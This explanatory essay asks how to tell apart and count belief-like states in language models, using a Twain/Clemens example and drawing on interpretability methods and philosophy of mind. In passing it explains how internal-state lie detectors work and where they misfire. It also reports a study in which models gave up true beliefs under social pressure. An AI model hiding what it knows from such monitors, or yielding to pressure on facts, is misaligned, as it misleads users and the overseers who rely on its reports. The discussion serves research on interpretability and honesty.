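# How to identify and count belief-like states in language models

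## Belief-like states in language models, and why it matters how they are told apart

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains such networks by their internal workings. Some researchers in the field look for belief-like states, which are internal states that represent something as true and guide the model's outputs accordingly, whether or not they amount to beliefs in the full human sense. Researchers who report such states need a rule for deciding whether two of them are the same belief or different ones. Philosophers call this individuation, and they have argued about it for human beliefs for more than a century.

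Samuel Clemens piloted steamboats on the Mississippi before he became famous as the writer Mark Twain. Suppose a model, when asked, says that Mark Twain piloted steamboats but won't say that Samuel Clemens did. (This is a toy case, since large current models know who Clemens was.) These answers fit three descriptions of the model's beliefs about steamboat piloting. It may have one belief, about the man himself, which the name "Clemens" fails to bring out. It may have a belief under the name "Twain" and no matching one under "Clemens". Or it may have two separate states, a confident one for Twain and a doubtful one for Clemens.

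The choice matters for lie detection. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a key strategy for catching models that lie, which is to work out what the model believes from its internal states and then look for outputs that don't match. If the model has a single belief about the man, its refusal to affirm the same thing of Clemens goes against that belief, and a monitor built on that assumption would raise an alarm. If the model has the belief under one name but lacks it under the name Clemens, it is merely ignorant and the alarm is false. Looking inside the network may help to decide which case holds, but only once someone has said what would count as finding one belief and what would count as finding two.

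### Inside the network

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each model splits text in its own way. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting interpretability tools for non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises that vector in a series of layers. Each layer first uses attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for the last token of "Mark Twain" can carry information about the whole name. Then a small network, the multilayer perceptron, processes each token's vector separately.

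Both parts work by adding to what is already there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the running total as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every component reads from and writes to. Write $h_0$ for a token's initial vector, and $a_i$ and $m_i$ for what attention and the perceptron contribute in layer $i$. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

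$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} (a_i + m_i)$$

and the model computes its probabilities for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

The vectors in the stream are called activations, and the model computes new ones for every input. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine what each layer does to the vectors passing through it, and they normally stay the same from one conversation to the next.

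A language model receives "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" as different tokens, and so as different vectors. Nothing in the spelling shows that both names refer to the same man. If the model connects them, the link must come from its weights or from something earlier in the conversation.

The difference between weights and activations corresponds to an older distinction in the philosophy of mind, between dispositional and occurrent states. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and this lasting belief is dispositional. Judging at this moment that France has won more medals than Australia is an occurrent state. Chalmers (2025) uses these examples in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, and places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. This is a good first approximation, but a fact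 that a user states early in a conversation can shape the answers for the rest of it without changing the weights.

In the Twain case, this distinction keeps a researcher from inferring two lasting beliefs just because the two questions produce different activations. Those activations are two occurrent states, as expected, since the questions contain different words. Either one or two lasting beliefs in the weights could underlie them.

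### What a state is made of and what it is about

When interpretability researchers say that a model has a "feature" for something, they sometimes mean an item inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes the thing outside the network that the item stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues recommend the standard philosophical distinction between the vehicle, which is whatever in the network does the representing, and the content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post, recommends the same distinction and illustrates it with the lines on a map and the territory that the map shows.

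In the Twain case, the vehicle is some pattern of weights or activations, the content is that Mark Twain piloted steamboats, and the referent is the man himself, whom both names stand for. The number of vehicles can differ from the number of contents. A network might store the same fact in two places, which makes two vehicles for one content, or it might spread a thousand facts over one block of weights so that no fact has a separate part of its own. "The model has two representations of Twain" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies whether the two are vehicles or contents.

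A belief also involves an attitude toward its content. Believing that a house is on fire and intending that it be on fire are different attitudes to the same content, with very different consequences. Detecting only which concepts are active in a system doesn't show which proposition it represents. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active may be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Even identifying the full proposition doesn't show whether the system takes it to be true, aims at it, or is supposing it for the sake of argument.

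### Reading states and changing them

Researchers use two kinds of technique to find vehicles and assign contents to them. Observational techniques read a model's internal state without changing it. The most common is the probe, a simple classifier. Researchers run the model on many statements already labelled true or false, save the activations at some layer, and train the probe to predict the labels from those activations alone. If the probe then does well on new statements, that layer contains information about truth.

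Finding information in a model's internal state with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Large networks carry a great deal of information, and a probe can pick up something that merely correlates with truth in the training examples. Interventional techniques address this by changing the internal state and observing the effect on the output.

Chalmers's best illustration combines probing with intervention. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to decode the position of the pieces from its activations, for example whether there is a black piece on square e4. A successful probe suggests that the network keeps track of the board. When researchers alter the activations so that the probe reads white on e4, the network makes moves that suit a white piece there. This shows that the state affects the network's moves as well as carrying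 information about the board, which is much stronger evidence that the network represents the board than the probe alone.

Belief-like states are easier to tell apart in Othello than in natural language, because each square has one name and the rules determine what follows from each position. In natural language, a model can arrive at the same person or fact in many ways.

### Whether these are beliefs at all

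Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. He was cautious partly because a bare language model only predicts sequences of text. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth some of the time as a by-product. A network trained to predict text might also track the truth, because doing so helps it predict. This argument does not establish whether any network actually does.

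A more awkward worry is that models' apparent beliefs can be unstable. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) pressed eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 to give up five well-established propositions. Some of the earlier models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that they and the user were friends and that friends trust each other. Newer models often held out longer, but none of the five propositions held up in every model. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence against "core" beliefs, which people protect even when they can't answer a challenge. They don't conclude that models have no beliefs, and people also give up ordinary beliefs under social pressure.

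Chalmers avoids the dispute by widening the category. We can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70 without settling whether it has a mind. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes. His later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". This broader category is enough for questions of individuation. Someone who denies that models believe anything can still ask whether the state that guides the answer about Twain is the one that ought to guide the answer about Clemens. But using these terms doesn't ensure that a model's states are stable. If its answers on some topic shift with every change of wording, there may be no state to individuate.

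Schwitzgebel's view in *Superficialism About Belief* would also require less for belief, but for a different reason. He holds that facts about belief depend only on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, not on deep architecture. If he is right, two vehicles in the network would not by themselves make two beliefs, and researchers would have to count beliefs by looking at how the model is disposed to act.

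### The thought log

Chalmers's larger proposal shows why we need a rule for when two belief-like states count as the same. His programme, which he calls propositional interpretability, aims to explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and probabilities. Its central challenge is to build a thought log, a record of a system's most important attitudes over time. The logging program would take in computational facts about the system, such as its weights, activations and inputs, perhaps with some facts about its surroundings, and produce a list that people can read. His sample log, for a chess program, records the goal of winning, then a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

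For the form of an entry Chalmers goes back to a 1974 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. An entry names the subject, the attitude, its degree, the time, and a proposition, which the log picks out by quoting a sentence that expresses it. In that format, somewhat shortened, two entries for the imagined model might read:

- Believes, to degree 0.97: "Mark Twain piloted steamboats."
- Believes, to degree 0.10: "Samuel Clemens piloted steamboats."

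The sentences serve only to pick out propositions, and these two could pick out one proposition or two. If they pick out one, the log shows the model as both nearly certain and very doubtful of it at the same moment, so either one of the entries is wrong or the model is in conflict with itself. If they pick out two, the log is consistent, but a reader who wants to know what the model thinks about the man has to be told separately that both lines concern him. Interpretability tools might one day supply the numbers, but we couldn't use them to tell which reading is right.

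The same difficulty recurs as the log continues. Suppose ten minutes later the model affirms that the author of *Huckleberry Finn* piloted steamboats. The logging program has to either add a line or treat the old one as confirmed. Chalmers would also like the log to show reasons, with links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they support, and such a link only makes sense if the belief now in use is the one already recorded. He discusses how long a log might get, since anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it. But even a short log needs a rule for when two lines record the same attitude.

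### Four tests for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein give the most developed account of what to look for, with four criteria. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as belief-like.

Accuracy comes first. What researchers decode should mostly be true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform so well. But a probe can easily score well on one set of sentences without detecting truth in general. In earlier work the two philosophers re-examined probes that had scored above 80% on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%.

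Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with each other. A model that counts as believing that Paris is in France shouldn't also count as believing that it isn't. Rewording a claim shouldn't change the result either, so a model should count as believing both "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", or neither.

Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. The evidence for this is mixed. In experiments that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false could differ between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes later work that replaces the single direction with two, one that generalizes to new topics and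 one that depends on whether the sentence is negated.

The last criterion, use, requires that the representation guide the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation as a belief.

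A state can do well on all four and still leave the Twain question open. "Mark Twain piloted steamboats" and the sentence about Clemens are both true, so accuracy doesn't help to tell them apart. A direction that separates true statements from false ones is, if anything, closer to an attitude than to a content. It marks statements as held true, including statements that express different beliefs. Even the umbrella experiment works only because the researcher chose beforehand which sentence's activation to push.

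Coherence looks more promising because it does mention sameness. Herrmann and Levinstein ask for consistent answers on sentences with "the same semantic content". If swapping "Clemens" for "Twain" preserves semantic content, the imagined model is incoherent, and its state counts as less belief-like for that reason. If it doesn't, the model may be coherent and simply not know that Twain was Clemens. We therefore can't apply the criterion to this case without a rule for when two sentences have the same semantic content. This is no great fault in a test for whether a state is belief-like, but some of its verdicts depend on a decision about individuation that is too obvious to notice in examples about cups and dogs.

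### Whether, which and how many

Three questions therefore need separate answers. Is a given state belief-like? Which belief is it? And how many such states does the model have?

Researchers can make progress on whether a state is belief-like while assuming answers to the other two questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a single number per case, read as a model's degree of belief, can predict the model's answers to held-out prompts. Each model received sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of which concerned patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time. They were much worse for weaker models. The paper leaves open whether this amounts to real belief,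 but it is good evidence that strong models act as if they have one underlying opinion on such a matter. However, the experimenters decided that all sixteen prompts were about the same unknown, so they did not have to find out whether the model would treat them that way.

A defence lawyer may work on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Philosophers call this acceptance. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish acceptance from belief in a language model, because a model's acceptances could guide its outputs and be consistent with one another much as beliefs are. They recommend observing the model's behaviour while varying the stakes and the evidence.

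Comparing answers is not enough to tell which belief a state is, as *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows. Two states can give the same answer now but respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a coin has landed heads once in two tosses, or twenty times in forty. An ideal observer who started with no opinion about the coin predicts heads with probability 0.5 in both cases. One more head raises the first prediction to 0.6 but the second only to about 0.51.

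Li and colleagues then gave language models the same evidence in two forms, a written-out record of tosses and a summary of its counts. An ideal observer would form the same belief from either. In five of the six models that the team ran on its own machines, states with matching estimates moved apart after the same sixteen new tosses, with one moving 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The team concludes that "a matched answer is not a matched belief" and counts two states as one belief only if they agree however the model is asked, both before and after the same new evidence. This rule for telling beliefs apart is strict, and a more lenient researcher could describe the same data as one belief held with two degrees of firmness. Under the strict rule, the model's different answers about Twain and Clemens are enough to show two beliefs. Had the model said yes to both, the question would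 still be open, because the answers might differ after new evidence.

The number of states depends on that rule and also on whose states they are. Smolin and Wilder let models reason aloud several times about the same case, then asked them repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. So a model can favor one answer overall but a different one in a particular conversation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that adopting a persona shifts a model's internal representations of truth only part of the way. In Chalmers's view, a user talks to something tied to the thread of a conversation, so one set of weights would have a great many holders of belief. The Twain case is a puzzle about names only if both answers come from the same holder. If a model affirms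 in one conversation that Twain piloted steamboats but fails to affirm it of Clemens in another, the explanation may be what happened earlier in each conversation.

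## Telling beliefs apart by what they are about

The simplest way to tell beliefs apart is by what they are about, regardless of how the network represents them. Two states are the same belief if and only if they ascribe the same property to the same referent. "Mark Twain piloted steamboats" and "Samuel Clemens piloted steamboats" express one belief, because both names refer to the same man. "Mark Twain smoked cigars" expresses another, because the property is different. If a belief concerns a relation, such as one man being taller than another, the states must ascribe the same relation to the same referents in the same order.

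### Objects and properties, or sets of worlds

Philosophers have worked this rule out in two ways. The first uses Russellian propositions, which take their name from Bertrand Russell and consist of the very things that a belief is about. In the notation of Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege’s Puzzle*, the content of the Twain belief would be

$$\langle \text{Twain},\ \text{having piloted steamboats} \rangle$$

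The first place in this pair holds the man himself, not his name or a description of him. Writing "Clemens" there gives the same pair, just as $2+2$ and $4$ are the same number. Heck uses "naïve view" for the theory that believing is just a relation between a thinker and a Russellian proposition. Few philosophers hold it in that pure form. Russell did, but he thought people could have such thoughts about very few things, partly because of cases like Twain's.

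The second way uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On this account, which Robert Stalnaker explored in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, the content of a sentence $S$ is the set of worlds in which it is true. If $W$ is the set of all possible worlds, then

$$[S] = \{\, w \in W : S \text{ is true in } w \,\}$$

Twain and Clemens are the same man in every possible world where he exists. If each name refers to the same person in all of those worlds, the two steamboat sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, so they have the same content.

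The two accounts agree about Twain but disagree about mathematics. If contents are sets of worlds, "$7+5=12$" and "there are infinitely many primes" have the same content, the whole of $W$, because both are true in every possible world. The same goes for every other theorem, so there is only one mathematical truth to believe, and a model that believes that $7+5=12$ also believes Fermat's last theorem. A thought log built on sets of worlds would need only one line for all of mathematics. Russellian propositions avoid this result because "$7+5=12$" is about 7, 5 and 12, while the other sentence is about primes.

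The problem also arises outside mathematics. Let $B$ be the set of worlds that fit everything a system believes, so that it believes $S$ when $B \subseteq [S]$. If $S$ entails $T$, then every world in $[S]$ is also in $[T]$, so $B \subseteq [T]$. The system therefore believes every logical consequence of what it believes, however remote. A defender can reply that someone who works through a proof learns a fact about language, that a certain string of symbols expresses the one necessary truth. But then mathematical discoveries would be discoveries about notation, which is hard to believe.

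Heck notes in *Intuition and the Substitution Argument* that the standard argument from names threatens sets of worlds just as much as Russellian propositions, so the choice between the two accounts makes no difference for names. The Russellian account is better to test because it has fewer other problems.

### What speaks for the rule

A belief about Twain is true if Twain has the property that the belief ascribes to him. To check whether a model is right about the steamboats, a researcher needs to know which man and which property the belief is about. A Russellian proposition specifies exactly these two things.

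The rule also lets very different thinkers share a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who believed that the earth moves and might have said so in Italian, while we believe the same thing and say it in English. Two language models differ more than Italian and English do. Their activation vectors may not even have the same length, so researchers can't simply look for the same vehicle in both. If we identify beliefs by referent and property, an auditor can still report that two models share a belief about Paris, or that a new model no longer has one of the old model's false beliefs.

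It also fits how researchers train probes. Since both names refer to the same thing, the steamboat sentence gets the label "true" whichever name it uses. A researcher who trains a probe on such labels treats the choice of name as irrelevant to what the probe should find.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because "Paris is in France" also gets the label "true". The labels separate true statements from false ones but don't distinguish the contents of statements that share a label. Heck argues that if the content of a belief were just its truth value, everyone would believe everything, because everyone has at least one true belief and at least one false one. Heck finds this absurd because beliefs sorted this way could never explain why one person acts differently from another. A good test of any rule for telling beliefs apart is whether the beliefs it distinguishes can explain such differences.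 Russellian propositions make far finer distinctions than truth values do, but they may still be too coarse to explain what thinkers do.

### What gives a model's states their referents

We can sort a model's states by what they refer to only if they refer to something. For a pattern of activations to refer to Twain, something must make it refer to him rather than to Henry James or to nothing.

According to causal and informational theories, what a state is about depends on its history. In *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, Rupert describes versions in which a mental symbol represents whatever has interacted with it causally in the right way, or whatever its activity carries information about. A symbol can carry information about one thing indirectly, by carrying information about another. This matters for a language model, which is connected to Twain only through text. Twain's life led people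 to write about him, their writing went into the training data, and training adjusted the weights until certain activations accompanied text about him.

But many things lie along that chain, including the word "Twain" and biographies of him, so the chain alone doesn't explain why the activations would be about the man himself. According to Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière add a second condition: the state must have acquired, through selection, the function of carrying information about the man. In a language model, training could be the selection process. A sceptic will object that training selects for predicting text, so the state's function is to carry information about text. One could reply, as Herrmann and Levinstein did about truth, that keeping track of the man may be a good way to predict what people write about him. This is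 plausible, but it needs evidence from actual networks.

If history fixes reference, identical systems can have different beliefs. Hilary Putnam made this point with a thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about how the liquid looks, tastes and behaves. Yet "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because each community has used the word for the liquid around it. The example supports externalism, the view that facts outside a thinker help settle what the thinker's words and thoughts are about.

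Suppose engineers on Twin Earth train a language model on text that matches ours letter for letter, with the same starting weights. The two models will be identical in every weight and activation. If we sort beliefs by referent, the models still have different beliefs about water, and no probe could find the difference. Some philosophers respond by adding a "narrow" content that the duplicates would share. Anyone who wants to keep sorting by referent needs information about a model's surroundings as well as its internals to build a thought log. Chalmers allows for this, and it makes little practical difference, because every model that researchers study learned from text written on Earth.

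Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to answer the objection that a system which receives only strings of symbols can't refer to anything. If ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they haven't said anything. But suppose a logic student named Luke, whose only information about Peano comes from an article consisting of that one sentence, sends it in a text message. He has said something false, because his claim is about Peano and it was Gödel who proved the result. The claim is about Peano even though the one substantive thing Luke believes about him is true only of Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Speakers can also rely on experts, which is how people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech".

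A model's training text has the same kind of history. If the model counts as part of the community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, however little it knows about him. But whether it counts is disputed. Mandelkern and Linzen think chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants because chatbots converse in ordinary ways, but they present this as first-glance evidence, not a decisive argument.

Mandelkern and Linzen also consider two conditions for reference that a model might fail. First, a speaker may have to draw some of the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Language models should meet this condition, since they are good at connecting words with other words. Second, a speaker may have to intend to refer. If this means intending to pick out whoever fits one's beliefs, the case of Luke is a counterexample, since his beliefs fit Gödel. If it means implicitly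 intending to use the word as others do, a model might lack that intention, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave the matter open. They ask only that we don't hold models to a stricter standard than small children, who refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, even if it succeeds, is only about words, and they deliberately set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. The name "Twain" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Twain, but nobody concludes that the encyclopedia has beliefs about him. Sorting a model's states by referent requires a further inference, from what a name refers to to what the internal states it activates are about. This inference is fairly safe for Twain, since the relevant states activate in response to his names, and we know whose names they are. Assigning a referent is much less safe for a feature that corresponds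 to no word in any human language, because there is no community's usage to appeal to.

Rhee raises a different objection, that a bare historical link leaves out how reference guides what a model does. Rhee would replace the link with a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which an expression comes to refer to its object. This may well describe what happens in a network better. But it is awkward for anyone who wants to sort beliefs by referent alone, because "Twain" and "Clemens" could easily have different profiles while naming the same man.

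### Frege's argument

Even if both names and the states behind them refer to the same man, the best-known objection to sorting beliefs by referent still stands. It goes back to an 1892 essay by the German logician Gottlob Frege. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* puts it, Frege argued that the cognitive value of an expression must be distinct from its ordinary reference. His argument applies to Twain as follows.

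1. A rational thinker can accept "Twain piloted steamboats" and at the same time reject "Clemens piloted steamboats".
2. If we sort contents by referent, the two sentences have the same content, so this thinker accepts and rejects one content.
3. To accept and reject one content at the same time is a logical mistake.
4. The thinker has made no logical mistake.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 together rule out sorting contents by referent. Frege concluded that a name contributes something besides its bearer. He called this the name's sense, and it includes a mode of presentation, a way the bearer is given to the thinker. "Twain" and "Clemens" present one man in two ways, so the two sentences express two contents.

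The first and fourth premises are hard to deny. Rupert imagines Mary, who knows American literature but has never learned that Mark Twain's given name was Samuel Clemens. If she rejects the sentence about Clemens, she lacks a biographical fact that she could not have worked out by thinking harder. The third premise is more open to challenge, because it assumes that a thinker who has the same content twice can notice that she does. If Mary can take in one content in two ways without realising it, then accepting it in one way and rejecting it in the other need not be a failure of logic. But anyone who makes this reply has to explain what the two ways are, and the explanation may turn out to fill the role that Frege gave to sense.

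The argument is less secure for a language model because it assumes a rational thinker who makes no logical mistake. We can't take that for granted, since Sokol and colleagues found that models' answers can be unstable. A model that affirms the sentence about Twain and denies the one about Clemens may simply be inconsistent.

### An argument from what beliefs do

Heck has a version of the argument that depends much less on logic. Fred is very fond of his neighbour, Sam Clemens, and admires the books of Mark Twain, but doesn't know they are the same man. He reads in the paper that Mark Twain has died and isn't much affected. Later the grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and he is very upset.

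The natural explanation for Fred's grief is that the grocer's words made him believe that Clemens had died. But if we sort beliefs by referent, Fred had already formed this belief when he read the newspaper, so it can't explain his grief. If he had skipped the paper that morning, the explanation would have been correct. It is odd that reading a notice about a novelist should take away our explanation of a man's grief over his neighbour. Philosophers call situations like Fred's Frege cases, in which a thinker has two representations of one thing and doesn't treat them as being about the same thing.

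The argument doesn't depend on how we would report Fred's beliefs. Heck stresses this because of a challenge from the philosopher Jennifer Saul. People say that Superman gets better restaurant tables than Clark Kent, even when they know the two are the same person. This can't be literally true, so we explain it away as a loose way of making some other point. Saul asks why we shouldn't also explain away our sense that "Lois believes that Clark is at the meeting" can be true while "Lois believes that Superman is at the meeting" is false.

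Heck answers with a story in which Lois Lane sits calmly at her desk, knowing that Clark is at a school board meeting, but rushes out when she hears that Superman is there. The two states affect her behavior differently, so they are different states, whatever English speakers say about them. Heck calls them the C-belief and the S-belief to avoid prejudging the matter.

Someone who sorts beliefs by referent might reply that perhaps Fred was upset by a new belief that his eccentric neighbour had died, which has a different content because it involves a description. Heck, who adapts this reply from the philosopher David Braun, asks why Fred formed that belief only when the grocer spoke. Fred had always known that Clemens was his neighbour, and by hypothesis he had believed since breakfast that Clemens was dead. He should easily have been able to infer that his neighbour was dead, yet it would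 have been irrational for him to do so before then.

The reply about language that we considered for theorems does no better. On that reply, Fred learned that the person named "Sam Clemens" had died. But he already knew that Clemens had that name and, on this theory, already believed that Clemens was dead, so the reply doesn't explain why he hadn't reached this conclusion earlier. It also doesn't help to say, in the spirit of Scott Soames, that Fred believed the man was dead and believed the man was his neighbour, but had never joined the two beliefs. He could have had both in mind at breakfast while wondering how Clemens was. The grocer's remark joined them, yet on this theory it told him nothing new. Each of these replies leads to another Frege case that it can't handle.

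In a 1994 book, Jerry Fodor made the more drastic suggestion that Frege cases have no psychological explanation. Psychological laws have exceptions because the mechanisms that carry out our thinking sometimes fail, and he suggested that Frege cases are among those exceptions. Heck replies that such cases are too common for that. Heck once saw a cat through the study window and took a minute or two to realise that it was Joe, the family's indoor cat, who had got out. People make discoveries like this all the time, and a psychology that couldn't explain them would fail to explain recognition. Fodor later abandoned the idea.

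Fodor's misfire explanation deserves a second look for language models. When a model answers correctly about Twain and wrongly about Clemens, it may have a single lasting belief in its weights that the tokens of "Samuel Clemens" fail to activate. The wrong answer counts against this explanation only if the state behind it also guides what the model does. Suppose the model is planning a museum exhibition on river pilots, and it includes Twain but leaves Clemens out because, it says, Clemens never worked on the river. If it keeps reasoning this way across many tasks, a state under each name guides what it does, and Heck's argument applies to the model as it does to Fred. A single wrong answer is much weaker evidence against a misfire.

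The argument establishes that Fred has two states. It doesn't show that they have different contents, and Heck acknowledges this. That leaves some room for the view that contents are tied to referents.

### Guises, vehicles and relations

One way to use that room is to add a third item to belief. For Salmón (2023), in *À Propos de Pierre, Does He . . . or Doesn’t He?*, a thinker takes in a proposition by means of a "guise", which is something like a way of taking it. Write $BEL(x, p, g)$ for "$x$ inwardly assents to $p$ by means of $g$". Then $x$ believes $p$ if

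$$\exists g\,[\,x \text{ grasps } p \text{ by means of } g \ \wedge\ BEL(x,p,g)\,]$$

and $x$ withholds belief from $p$ if

$$\exists g\,[\,x \text{ grasps } p \text{ by means of } g \ \wedge\ \neg BEL(x,p,g)\,]$$

Mary can believe the proposition about Twain under one guise and withhold belief from it under another without contradicting herself. This removes the third premise of Frege's argument, so the proposition $p$ can still be a plain Russellian one, made up of a man and a property.

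Heck argues, however, that guises have to be more detailed than a single way of taking a whole proposition. Someone who believes that Twain was taller than Orwell and that Orwell was taller than Joyce Carol Oates can conclude that Twain was taller than Oates, but only if they think of Orwell in the same way both times. How they think of Twain and of Oates affects which belief they end up with. So we need a way of thinking for each thing the proposition is about. A proposition together with a way of thinking of each of its parts is very close to what Frege proposed, and Heck calls theories of this kind "crypto-Fregean". They keep the Russellian proposition but distinguish Mary's two beliefs only by their guises.

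Fodor made another proposal in a 1990 paper. As Rupert presents it, Mary has two vehicles that represent the same man. Her states have the same content but count as different states because they involve different vehicles, which have different causes and effects. This proposal ought to appeal to interpretability researchers, because they can hope to find vehicles but not guises.

The standard objection, from the philosopher Murat Aydede, is that if a belief state depends partly on its vehicle, two people can be in the same state only if they share a vehicle, and nobody has a good way of matching vehicles between people. Rupert explains that vehicles are hard to match by what they cause, because each one sits in a network of beliefs and memories peculiar to its owner, and hard to match by neurons, because brains are wired differently. Language models raise a similar problem, since a direction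 in one model's activations has no automatic counterpart in another's. The proposal therefore loses one of the main attractions of sorting by referent, which was that it made thinkers easy to compare.

Susan Schneider answers that we don't need to match vehicles across thinkers. Each thinker only needs to have two vehicles for one thing and not link them as standing for the same thing. Two models could both fail to connect Twain with Clemens even if their vectors had nothing in common. Rupert accepts this but thinks it leaves something out. Suppose a crowd flees a villain while Clark Kent stands among them, unrecognised. The fact that each person has two unlinked vehicles for him doesn't fully explain why they run instead of asking him for help. The vehicle active at that moment must also be the one connected to thoughts of someone mild-mannered and weak. Rupert identifies these further thoughts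 by their Russellian contents, which people can share.

A difference in vehicles is also not enough to establish a difference in beliefs. If a network had two copies of one fact about Twain that always worked together, nothing in the model's behaviour would give us a reason to count two beliefs.

Heck's own solution avoids this problem by locating the difference in how states are related. Consider the inference "Clemens has died; Clemens is my neighbour; so my neighbour has died". Fred can draw it without the extra premise that the two Clemenses are the same man, because he already takes both beliefs to be about the same man. If the first premise were "Twain has died", he would need the extra premise that Twain is Clemens. Heck says that the first pair of beliefs is "formally related" and the second pair is not. Something in the brain or the network must produce this relation, but we can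 use the relation in an explanation without knowing what produces it. Being formally related requires less than a full inferential role does, since it concerns only whether a thinker takes two beliefs to be about the same thing.

None of these philosophers still sorts beliefs by referent, though all of them can still sort contents that way. Salmón needs guises to tell beliefs apart, Fodor needs vehicles, and Heck, who tried to stay as close to the naïve view as possible, concedes that it is false as a theory of belief.

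### One line in the log

Under the original rule, the two lines in the imagined model's thought log should be one line, that this man piloted steamboats. The model has one belief about him, which the name "Clemens" does not elicit.

This is a reasonable way to grade the model's answers. Its doubt about Clemens is a mistake about the same man it was right about earlier, and anyone measuring accuracy should count it as one. But this method is a bad basis for a lie detector, which would flag the answer whether the model was hiding what it knew or had never connected the two names. To separate these cases, the detector would have to test whether the model treats its two states as being about one man.

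## Telling beliefs apart by their role in inference

Fred's belief that Twain had died left him unmoved, while his belief that Clemens had died upset him badly. Many philosophers think this difference in effects makes them two beliefs. They sort beliefs by inferential role, which is what leads a thinker into a state and what the state then leads the thinker to conclude or do. On this view, two states are the same belief exactly when they have the same role, so two beliefs can be different even if both are about the same man.

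### What belongs to a role

The idea works best for logical words. As *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* explains, a mental symbol means "and" if accepting both P and Q leads a thinker to accept the compound that joins them with that symbol, and accepting the compound leads the thinker to accept each part. Ordinary words have messier inferential roles. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, someone who understands "brother" will infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and then infer "x has parents".

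The belief that Twain piloted steamboats has the same kind of role. Someone might form it after reading a biography, and it might lead them to conclude that he knew the Mississippi, or to include him in an exhibition on river pilots. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) counts what a belief would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does, but he excludes effects unrelated to meaning. If happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, for example, that has no bearing on what they are about.

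The philosopher Hartry Field published an influential version in 1977, which Block describes as based on conditional probability. The basic idea fits in one line. Write $P(A \mid C)$ for how likely a thinker takes $A$ to be on the supposition that $C$ is true. Then $A$ and $B$ have the same role for that thinker if

$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C) \quad \text{for every sentence } C$$

This standard is hard to meet. Let $A$ be the steamboat sentence about Twain and $B$ the one about Clemens, and suppose that a model is 97% confident of each. Their roles still differ if the model leaves open that Twain and Clemens are two men. It can then suppose that Twain piloted steamboats and Clemens didn't, which gives $A$ probability 1 and $B$ probability 0. The roles coincide only if the model is certain that $A$ and $B$ are either both true or both false.

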